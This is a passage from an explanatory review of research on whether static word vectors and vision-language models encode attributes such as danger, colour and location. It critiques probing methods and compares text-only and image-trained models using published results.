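Sommerauer and Fokkens cautiously concluded that word vectors capture danger but not colour. They attributed the high scores for "is black" and "made of wood" to a remaining bias in the examples. Many of the things not made of wood were animals and foods, so a classifier could succeed by recognising those. For danger, they could check for this bias by using only the crowd workers' examples, which are harder. The classifiers still scored 0.86, against 0.61 for similarity to the average.

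The result for danger is weaker than the gap between 0.88 and 0.58 suggests, because 63% of the examples were dangerous and always answering "yes" would have scored 0.77. The linear classifier covers about half of the distance from 0.77 to a perfect score. For yellow and red it covers 10% and 15% of the equivalent distance, so it still does better on danger than on those two colours.

Individual answers were more impressive. The classifiers labelled the rhinoceros as dangerous but not the giraffe or the zebra. They also labelled cocaine as dangerous, though its vector is far from the average vector for dangerous things. The neural network correctly classified "screwdriver" and "imitation pistol" as not dangerous.

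But a classifier can beat similarity to the average without finding anything that dangerous things share. Suppose weapons sit at (1, 0), drugs at (0, 1) and a harmless object at (0.3, 0.3). The average of the dangerous things is (0.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as the harmless object, so cosine similarity wrongly ranks that object above both weapons and drugs. A linear classifier that adds the two coordinates and labels any sum above 0.8 as dangerous gets all three right, but it has learned only that weapons are dangerous and that drugs are dangerous.

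### When a duck's nearest neighbour is a rabbit

Later results suggest that the probe finds only the category. In *Diagnosing Semantic Properties in Distributional Representations of Word Meaning*, Sommerauer (2022) built a larger set of examples for 21 attributes, with negative examples that resemble the positive ones. The vectors again came from skip-gram, the method behind the original FastText, trained on Wikipedia, newswire or Google News.

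Sommerauer also tested the classifiers on a control task that they could solve only through similarity. She started with a random word, added its nearest neighbour, then that word's nearest neighbour, and continued until the chain had as many words as the real attribute had positive examples. Words in such a chain resemble one another but need not share any particular attribute. With the Wikipedia vectors, classifiers did better on the real attribute than on the control for 11 of the 21 attributes. These included "dangerous" but only one of the five colours, yellow. With the other two sets of vectors, classifiers did not do better on "dangerous" than on the control.

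A second check looked at test words whose nearest neighbour in the training set has the opposite label. For "can fly", the classifier was right about the puffin, although the closest training word was "penguin". It was wrong about the duck, whose closest training word was "rabbit". These are some of the results for the Wikipedia vectors:

| Attribute | Correct when the nearest training word has the same label | Correct when it has the opposite label |
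|---|---|---|
| dangerous | 27 of 28 | 7 of 14 |
| sweet | 37 of 47 | 4 of 14 |
| can fly | 33 of 36 | 5 of 12 |
| red | 28 of 31 | 16 of 29 |
| used in cooking | 40 of 46 | 14 of 16 |
| All 21 attributes | 641 of 716 (90%) | 132 of 267 (49%) |

A classifier that copied the label of the nearest training word would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. The real classifiers did better than that, but no better than chance on the difficult words.

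The method can find a specific direction when the vectors contain a strong one. Sommerauer ran the same check on whether a word refers to a woman, as "actress" and "nun" do, using sets of matching size and balance. On the difficult words, the classifiers were right in 174 of 216 cases (81%).

Sommerauer concludes that classifiers for most attributes learn fine-grained categories instead of the attribute, revising a more hopeful 2018 interpretation of the results for "is dangerous". The overall pattern is more trustworthy than the result for any one attribute. With the newswire vectors, the classifiers correctly classified only 1 of 10 difficult words for "dangerous" but 12 of 16 for "sweet". Some labels are also debatable. For example, wolves and deer are labelled as able to swim, but lions and llamas are not.

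### The right country, but not the right place in it

The same issue affects Barenholtz's probes for where places are. Averaged static vectors predict the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, but a probe can do well on this task by recognising the country, so the result doesn't by itself show that the vectors contain something like a map.

The Norwegian cities Oslo and Tromsø are at latitudes 60 and 70, and the Italian cities Rome and Milan are at 42 and 45. A probe that detects only the country would predict the average for each pair, 65 for both Norwegian cities and 43.5 for both Italian ones. Its R² would be 0.89, even though its predictions don't show which city in either country is farther north.

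To separate the two kinds of information, Barenholtz subtracts each country's average from the predictions and from the true coordinates, then correlates what is left. A probe that recognises only countries scores zero. He applied this to about 6,700 places that the probes had not trained on:

| Vectors | R² for latitude | Correlation within countries, latitude | Correlation within countries, longitude |
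|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| word2vec | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

GloVe barely orders places within a country, and Llama-2-7B does so better but still weakly. Knowing the country is nearly enough for a high score, because predicting each place's latitude as its country's average gives an R² of 0.96. Similarly, probes can often place historical figures' deaths in roughly the right century, but no model orders them well within a century.

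The words closest to the place names suggest how a probe can predict location from text alone. In GloVe, names of places farther east are closer to British spellings, such as "organising", while names of places farther west are closer to the names of American universities, such as "purdue" and "baylor". Spelling habits correlate with longitude, just as being food correlates with being sweet.

The information may still be present despite these low correlations. A probe trained on the whole world can reduce its error most by fitting differences between countries, since these make up nearly all of the variation. Barenholtz removed everything from Llama's vectors that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. The correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. Llama's vectors evidently contained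 more about location within a country than the first probe used. He doesn't report the same step for GloVe.

### Sweet foods against other foods

A similar test for objects would check whether a probe can tell sweet foods from other foods. We could pair each sweet food with each unsweet food and count how often the probe gives the sweet one the higher value. A probe that only recognises food would give both about the same value and be right half the time.

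It would be best to train the probe within the category as well, given what happened with Llama. With few examples per category, a researcher could instead subtract the average vector of each category from its members:

x′ = x − μ_c

Here x is the vector of a concept, μ_c is the average vector of its category c, and x′ is the vector used to train the probe. Subtracting the food average from "lemon" and the tool average from "hammer" would remove the average difference between foods and tools. The averages should be computed without using the attribute labels.

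Testing a probe within one category works only for attributes that vary within that category, such as danger among animals or colour among vegetables. It can't test "is a mammal" among mammals. The probe can also still rely on smaller categories, so a probe for sweetness among foods could succeed by telling desserts from meat. Splitting the foods further would help, but each group would soon have too few members. There may also be no clear point at which to stop splitting, because a narrow enough category is little more than a set of shared attributes.

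Grand and colleagues' semantic projection comes closest to such a test for GloVe, because it orders things within one category. Its median correlation with people's ratings is 0.47, much higher than GloVe's correlations for places within countries. An early version of the study, *Semantic projection* (2018), suggests the approach may extend to features with several distinct values, such as number of legs. Sommerauer's pairs of neighbours are a stricter test, because a duck and a rabbit are more alike than a whale and a mouse.

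Neither study included image encoders, and nobody seems to have compared image encoders with word vectors within categories. Such a comparison could widen or narrow the 11-point gap between GloVe and SigLIP. Image encoders might keep more of their lead on colour, because photographs show that a lemon is yellow and a lime is green. The best image encoders also do well on taste, but photographs give no direct evidence of taste, so much of that score could disappear.

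## What changes when word representations are combined with images or trained on them

If photographs contain information about lemons that GloVe lacks, joining an image vector to GloVe's vector for "lemon" should make a lemon's attributes easier to predict. Researchers tried this years before CLIP, at first by treating pictures as another kind of context to count.

### Counting pictures along with words

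Landauer and Dumais suggested in 1997 that a table of word counts could also have columns for pictures. "Rabbit" and "hare" would then be similar because both go with pictures of rabbits. Bruni, Tran and Baroni (2014), in *Multimodal Distributional Semantics*, built something close to this. Their software picks out recurring visual details, called visual words, and a word's image vector counts how often each one appears in pictures associated with the word. If one visual word were a striped patch, "tiger" and "zebra" would both have high counts for it.

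They then joined each word's text counts and image counts into one vector. According to *Learning grounded word meaning representations on similarity graphs*, they compressed the result with SVD, much as Numberbatch's builders did with GloVe and word2vec. The combined vectors consistently beat vectors from text alone at predicting how closely people think two words are related and at sorting nouns into classes.

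Silberer, Ferrari and Lapata (2013), in *Models of semantic representation with visual attributes*, replaced the visual words with named attributes. They trained classifiers to detect visual attributes in 688,000 images of more than 500 concepts, and added the classifiers' predictions to a text model. This also improved the fit to human data.

Such gains don't quite prove that the pictures contained something the text lacked. Suppose two sets of vectors both record how sour things are, each with random errors that have a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent, averaging the two sets reduces the standard deviation to about 1.4, even though neither set contains a fact the other lacks. Combining two sets of text vectors can improve accuracy in the same way, as may have happened in Numberbatch.

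A good control is therefore to add more text instead of images. Bruni, Tran and Baroni did this in *Distributional semantics from text and images* and found that image features helped at least as much as further text features. The two kinds of features also helped with different aspects of the tasks, which random error wouldn't explain. In *Distributional Semantics in Technicolor*, Bruni, Boleda and colleagues (2012) found a similar difference when they tested images alone. Their visual models were worse than text models at judging how related words are in general, but as good or better on words with a visual meaning, such as colour terms.

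### Adding images to GloVe

Derby, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Using sparse semantic embeddings learned from multimodal text and image data*, trained GloVe on Wikipedia, with 1,000 numbers per word, and tested single attributes. Their image vectors had 6,144 numbers and came from a version of AlexNet, the classifier that Collell and Moens compared with GloVe. Each image vector was an average over up to 1,000 pictures.

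The simplest way to combine the two is to put them end to end:

v = [α v_text, (1 − α) v_image]

Derby and colleagues set α to 0.5 so that text and images counted equally. They also tried a more elaborate method, joint non-negative sparse embedding, which looks for one short list of numbers per word from which both original vectors can be rebuilt. It minimises

Σ_i [ ‖x_i − a_i D_x‖² + ‖y_i − a_i D_y‖² + λ Σ_k a_ik ]

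The symbols are:

- x_i is the text vector of word i, and y_i is its image vector.
- a_i is the new vector, with 200 numbers, none of them negative.
- D_x and D_y are two tables that translate the new vector back into text and image vectors.
- λ is the price of using large numbers, which pushes most entries of a_i to zero.

Suppose the new vector for "lemon" is zero except for 0.9 in one position and 0.4 in another. The program must then rebuild GloVe's vector for "lemon" from the two matching rows of D_x, and the image vector from the two matching rows of D_y, using 0.9 and 0.4 as the weights both times. A position is most useful if it captures something that affects both how people write about things and how those things look.

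These are the F1 scores for predicting attributes from feature norms:

| Vectors | Visual | Other senses | Functional | Encyclopedic | Taxonomic | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 31.3 | 26.5 | 28.3 | 23.5 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| GloVe | 35.9 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 30.9 | 61.5 | 37.0 |
| GloVe, sparse | 35.1 | 36.7 | 34.6 | 31.2 | 59.5 | 35.9 |
| GloVe and images, end to end | 36.7 | 36.6 | 38.4 | 31.6 | 64.5 | 37.6 |
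| GloVe and images, joint sparse | 40.3 | 36.0 | 38.0 | 31.1 | 64.9 | 38.8 |

The fairest comparison is between the two sparse rows, because they differ mainly in whether images are included. Images add 2.9 points overall, with about 5 points for visual attributes and for classes, 3 for uses, and nothing for the other senses or for encyclopedic facts. The pictures probably contributed information about how things look, because we would expect a more even gain if it came only from averaging out random errors.

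The method of combination mattered as much as the images did. Concatenating the word and image vectors raised GloVe's score by less than a point and lowered word2vec's from 32.4 to 27.1, while the joint method brought word2vec to 37.1 with the same images. Concatenation probably did worse because its vectors have 7,144 numbers, most of them from images, and a probe has to fit a weight to each number from a few hundred concepts. So a lack of improvement from concatenation doesn't show that the images contained no useful information.

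Adding GloVe to the images helped much more than adding the images to GloVe, partly because image classifiers were weak in 2012. SigLIP now scores 11 points higher than GloVe on the attribute test of Oneata and colleagues. Combining SigLIP with GloVe would show whether GloVe still adds anything to a modern image encoder.

### Rotating one space onto another

Combining word vectors with image vectors can succeed even if the two arrange concepts quite differently. Researchers compare the arrangements by trying to map one space onto the other.

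Suppose an image encoder places lemon at (1, 0), hammer at (0, 1) and lime at (0.8, 0.6), while the word vectors place "lemon" at (0, 1) and "hammer" at (−1, 0). Rotating the image vectors 90 degrees counterclockwise matches lemon and hammer exactly to their word vectors and moves lime to (−0.6, 0.8). If the word vector for "lime" is near that point, the two spaces arrange the three concepts similarly. If it is at (0.6, 0.8) instead, the rotation predicts its position incorrectly, because "lime" is as close to "lemon" as in the image space but on the side away from "hammer".

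With hundreds of dimensions and thousands of concepts, a program finds the best turn by Procrustes analysis. If the columns of A are the image vectors of the training concepts and the columns of B are their word vectors, it looks for the matrix Ω that minimises

‖ΩA − B‖, subject to ΩᵀΩ = I

The condition allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve all distances and angles. The problem has an exact solution, Ω = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of BAᵀ. The test is then whether Ω also works for concepts that were not used to compute it.

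Allowing only rotations makes this a test of how the word vectors are arranged. A more flexible map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so it can succeed with almost any arrangement that contains the right information.

### From GloVe to pictures of cats

Ilharco, Zellers and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Contextual Language Models for Common Ground with Visual Representations*, used a flexible map of this kind, a small neural network, and included GloVe. They took words from photo captions and used an object detector to find the matching part of each photograph. The network learned to turn the vector for a word like "cat" into the detector's vector for the cat in the picture. Training covered 1,400 kinds of object, and the test used 200 others. For each word, the program had to pick the right image patch out of 1,000:

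| Vectors | Right kind of object | Exact patch | Exact patch in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.0% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| GloVe | 87.3% | 5.1% | 18.5% |
| BERT | 88.1% | 12.0% | 36.0% |
| ViLBERT, trained with images | 90.8% | 15.4% | 42.4% |

GloVe does about as well as BERT at finding the right kind of object, and training with images adds little. Differences appear only when the task is to find the particular object a caption describes, such as a sleeping cat. GloVe can't do this because it gives the word "cat" the same vector whether the cat is sleeping or running. When Ilharco and colleagues hid the rest of the caption from BERT, it did slightly worse than GloVe.

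GloVe's 87.3% is impressive for vectors not trained on images, but the task is easier than it sounds. The 200 test objects were new to the mapping network, but the detector had learned all 1,600 kinds of object from labelled examples, so its vectors were already sorted by kind. The split was also random, so a test object could have a close relative among the training objects. The network may match "cat" to pictures of cats using little more than the fact that cats resemble dogs in both the word vectors and the image vectors.

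### Do language and vision models converge?

Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, applied the stricter Procrustes test to 14 image encoders and 14 language models. They gave each concept one image vector, averaged over its photographs, and one word vector, averaged over sentences from Wikipedia. They used 70% of the concepts to find the rotation that best aligned the image vectors with the word vectors. They then applied it to the image vectors of the other 30% and checked which of 79,059 words and phrases had the closest vectors.

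In the best pairing, the image encoder ResNet-152 with the language model OPT-30B, the right word was among the closest 100 for 64.1% of the concepts, compared with 0.15% expected by chance. Using only word length and frequency gave 0.6%, so these alone don't explain the match. Larger language models matched the image encoders better, with no sign of levelling off.

ResNet had learned from class labels, which people expressed in words. The largest ViT-MAE provides better evidence because it learned only by filling in missing parts of pictures. With OPT-30B, it still reached 54% to 57%, depending on how varied a concept's photographs were.

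Such results support the idea that language and vision models converge because both describe the same world. Huh and colleagues popularized this idea in 2024 as the "platonic representation hypothesis", which holds that models with enough training data end up with similar representations, whatever the kind of data. Li and colleagues also argue that if a simple rotation connects words with pictures, a text-trained model has at least some of the link to the world that critics say it lacks.

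The match is coarse, though. The exact word came first for only about one concept in twenty, and Li and colleagues say that 100 neighbours correspond roughly to a broad class of meaning. For a picture of a carabiner, the closest words include "clamp", "wrench" and "screwdriver". These words are related to "carabiner", but they don't show that the two spaces distinguish a carabiner from a wrench in the same way.

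Spelling also affects which words are closest to a picture. For a picture of a royal palm, they include "palm" and "palmyra palm", but also "palais" and "palatines", which presumably share only their first letters with "palm".

The rotation also needs example pairs of words and pictures to start from. As few as 297 pairs gave results well above chance, but every method that Li and colleagues tried without pairs failed. They suspect that enough random restarts might remove the need for pairs.

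Li and colleagues did not test GloVe, FastText or Numberbatch, but their word vectors were static in one important way. Averaging over sentences gives each word a single vector that blends all its meanings. The share of words among the closest 100 falls steeply as the number of meanings rises:

| Meanings | ViT-MAE and OPT | ResNet and OPT | ResNet and BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 47.4% | 57.2% | 47.3% |
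| Two or three | 31.8% | 39.6% | 29.7% |
| Four or more | 19.9% | 25.4% | 23.6% |

Having one vector per word evidently doesn't prevent a match with images, at least for words like "hammer". It is a serious handicap for words like "bat" and "bow", and presumably would be for GloVe too.

Two representation spaces can share a broad layout and still differ on attributes that require perception. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which text-only language models matched people less well on conceptual features that involve the senses or movement than on those that don't.

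### Which words move between FastText and CLIP

Tikhonov, Bylinina and Paperno (2023), in *Leverage Points in Modality Shifts*, approached the question from the other side and looked for where the arrangements differ. They started with the 1,000 most frequent words in FastText, paired each with its 100 nearest neighbours, and kept about 13,000 pairs of nouns, such as "city" and "hometown". For each pair they computed the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) in FastText and in CLIP's text encoder, and divided one by the other. If two words are 0.2 apart in FastText and 0.4 apart in CLIP, their distance has doubled. Tikhonov and colleagues ranked the pairs by this ratio and tested which properties of the words predict the rank:

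| Properties | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Concreteness | 8.7% |
| Word frequency | 0.5% |
| Both | 9.5% |
| Both, plus word classes | 19.5% |
| Both, plus emotional tone | 10.8% |
| Both, plus WordNet relations | 10.3% |
| Both, plus ConceptNet relations | 10.3% |

Concreteness is how directly people can experience a thing through the senses, so "lemon" is concrete and "justice" is not. It predicts the shift better than frequency does, as one would expect if images were responsible. Word classes, such as animal, food or feeling, add another 10 points. The relation between the two words, such as whether they are synonyms or one is a part of the other, matters very little.

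About 80% of the variation remains unexplained. Some of it must come from differences unrelated to images, since FastText and CLIP also have different designs and learned from different text. The contribution of word classes supports this, because it is 10 points in the comparison with FastText but only 3 to 4 points in the comparisons with two contextual models that process the word on its own. If images alone explained this contribution, it should be similar in all three comparisons.

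The study also compares only pairs that are neighbours in FastText, so it can detect words that CLIP moves apart but not words that CLIP brings together from far away. For example, training on images might bring "lemon" and "tennis ball" closer together because the objects have a similar colour and size, but the two words are probably not neighbours in FastText.

### Black, sable and white

Comparing CLIP with FastText can't isolate the effect of images because the two differ in too many other ways. Newer studies therefore compare a language model with a version of itself that was trained further on images and text. Developers build most vision-language models this way, by connecting an existing language model to an image encoder. Researchers can then give both versions the same text-only questions.

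Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with several such pairs in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* and also tested GloVe and word2vec. Their word test consists of 349 sets of three adjectives, such as "black", "sable" and "white". A model passes a set if its vector for "black" is closer to its vector for the synonym "sable" than to its vector for the opposite "white", so guessing would score 50%. They gave the contextual models each word in three sentences and looked up the static vectors directly.

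| Model | Trained with images? | Visual words | Other senses | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | no | 57.8% | 69.1% | 62.5% |
| word2vec | no | 65.0% | 71.3% | 67.6% |
| BERT | no | 70.4% | 74.7% | 72.2% |
| VisualBERT | yes | 65.5% | 62.3% | 64.2% |
| Mistral-7B | no | 63.6% | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6, built on Mistral-7B | yes | 65.0% | 69.2% | 66.8% |
| CLIP | yes | 75.4% | 65.1% | 71.1% |

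Opposites are hard for any method that learns from context, because people write about black dresses and white dresses in much the same way. The word "sable" is also rare and appears in unusual contexts. Static vectors still do surprisingly well. Word2vec slightly outperforms LLaVA and beats VisualBERT by more, though both models were trained with images.

Yang and colleagues conclude that visual training brings no clear advantage, which is right for the matched pairs. CLIP is an exception: it beats GloVe by 18 points on visual words but trails it by 4 on words for the other senses. There are about 200 sets of visual words, so each score on them has a standard error of roughly 3 points. The 18-point lead is therefore far too large to be due to chance, though the 4-point deficit could easily be.

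CLIP's training may explain this. To match captions with photographs, its text encoder has to separate "a black dress" from "a white dress", because they describe different pictures. Its training does not similarly force it to separate "salty" from "sugary". LLaVA and VisualBERT began as language models and may have kept most of the original arrangement of their word representations.

Yang and colleagues also wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions, such as which fruit has the roughest skin. In all four matched pairs of models, the version with visual training scored higher, by 1.6 to 3.4 points, with an average gain of 2.3. This gain is small and may not come from images, because two of the pairs compare a plain language model with a vision model that was also trained to follow instructions, or are otherwise hard to match exactly. Instruction training without any images changed Qwen2-7B's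 score by 1.5 points.

The best model in that study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 69% of the questions correctly, compared with 86% for people. It dates from 2024, so its score doesn't show what current models can do.

### Knowing that a dog is a mammal, and using it

Further training can also change how a model uses what it has learned, which a test of word vectors would not detect. Qin, Varghese and colleagues used seven matched pairs of models to separate this effect from changes in the knowledge itself (*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, NeurIPS 2025).

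The models read a description of a scene, for example one with a dog on a yellow surfboard, and then a question, such as whether there are any mammals in it. For each question, the program made four more by replacing "mammals" with something wrong, such as "fruits". A model got credit only if it answered all five correctly. The test used no images, but the version with visual training did better in six of the seven pairs.

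Qin and colleagues then looked for the source of the gain. They first asked the models directly whether, for example, a cat is an animal. Both versions did about equally well in most pairs, with one Llama model as the exception. To compare how the models arrange concepts internally, they also computed how similar each concept was to every other concept in each version. These similarities correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 between the two versions in each pair. Both versions also agreed about equally well with WordNet's hierarchy, at roughly 0.4.

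They also compared the input layers, whose fixed vectors resemble GloVe's. If images had improved these vectors, "dog" should have moved closer to "mammal" than to "fruit", but this happened in none of the seven pairs.

The models differed only when they processed whole questions. Qin and colleagues closely examined one pair, Qwen2.5 and its vision version, Qwen2.5-VL. The similarity between "dog" in the description and "mammal" in the question predicted correct answers better for Qwen2.5-VL than for Qwen2.5. The researchers conclude that visual training leaves taxonomic knowledge largely unchanged but makes models better at applying it.

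The result may not carry over to GloVe, whose predictions of classes improved by about 5 points when Derby and colleagues added images. The large language models had less room to improve, since most already answered the direct questions about classes well. Running the same analysis on colours would be more informative, because writers often leave them unstated.

The evidence that pictures caused the improvement is weaker. Qin and colleagues found that the vision model did better on questions where the members of a class look alike, as horses and other equines do. The estimated effect was 0.52 (standard error 0.19) for the vision model and 0.23 (standard error 0.17) for the text model, and only the first was statistically significant. But if the two estimates were independent, their difference of 0.29 would have a standard error of about 0.25, so it could well be due to chance. Vision models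 are also trained on a lot of additional text, much of it presumably about scenes. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training the language models on that text without the pictures.

### Larger gains on concrete questions

*Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) reports much larger gains. It compares two sizes of Llama 3.1 with the Llama 3.2 Vision models built on them, using seven standard tests of reading and reasoning, again without images. Accuracy was 68.0% for the smaller text model and 77.5% for its vision counterpart. For the larger pair, it was 78.8% and 85.5%. The gap was widest on the most concrete questions, which Roy and colleagues take as a sign that visual training helps with words for visible things.

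However, the result is hard to interpret. Roy and colleagues measured a question's concreteness by averaging over its words, and they counted names missing from the ratings as maximally concrete. They also pooled all seven tests, so the more concrete questions may come from different tests than the more abstract ones.

They add that the vision models group words of similar concreteness more tightly, and that the effect is largest for the most concrete words. The second claim does not match their results. In the smaller models, their measure of spread fell from 0.76 to 0.66 for the most concrete words and from 0.87 to 0.75 for the most abstract. Words like "justice" moved together at least as much as words like "apple", which would be surprising if images were the cause.

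The size of the overall gain, nearly ten points, is puzzling. Qin and colleagues mention that Meta's report on the Llama 3 models argued for leaving the language part of a model unchanged during visual training, to avoid harming its performance on text. If Meta did this, the vision models should answer text-only questions much as the text models do. The gain would then have to come from something else, such as the choice of model versions or the way the software formats the questions.

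### A photograph can make the answer worse

Roy and colleagues also had the larger models rate how concrete words are, and found that the vision model agreed somewhat better with people. Jiang and colleagues gave other models a similar task and found nearly the opposite. Their models rated about 2,100 words for concreteness, from 1 to 5, and for imagery (how easily a word brings a picture to mind), from 1 to 7. The closest match between models is Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. These are their typical errors (RMSE) against human ratings:

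| Words | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-VL, no image | Qwen2.5-VL, with a photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.72 | 0.77 | 1.07 |
| Concrete | 0.77 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| Low imagery | 1.39 | 1.64 | 2.34 |
| High imagery | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.01 |

Without an image, the vision model is worse than the text model on three of the four sets of words. Adding a photograph found by searching for the word lowers the vision model's error for concrete and easily pictured words and raises it for the others. For "nature", which people rate at 2.92, the model answered 3 with a blank image and 5 with a real photograph, apparently because it rated the picture instead of the word.

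Fifty participants who rated 500 of the words also gave higher ratings when they saw a photograph, but they didn't show the general loss of accuracy that the models did. Telling the models that the image might be irrelevant removed some of the errors, mainly on words that are hard to picture.

Jiang and colleagues may disagree with Roy and colleagues because one study used Llama and the other Qwen, or because the tasks differed. Roy and colleagues had words rated within a question and compared the whole spread of ratings with the human one, while Jiang and colleagues used single words and average ratings. Each study had only one matched pair, which is too few to tell which of these differences matters.

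Jiang and colleagues found photographs most useful for concrete words, and Oneata and colleagues tested image encoders only on photographs of concrete objects.

None of these studies separates the effect of the pictures from the effect of the text that comes with them. A small experiment could do this for word vectors by training GloVe on the captions of a large image collection, without the images, and comparing it with a text encoder trained on the same captions and their pictures. If GloVe did nearly as well on "is yellow", the advantage of multimodal training for colour would come largely from the way people write captions. Any remaining gap could come from the pictures or from the text encoder being a more powerful network. Training the same encoder on the captions alone would distinguish between these explanations.
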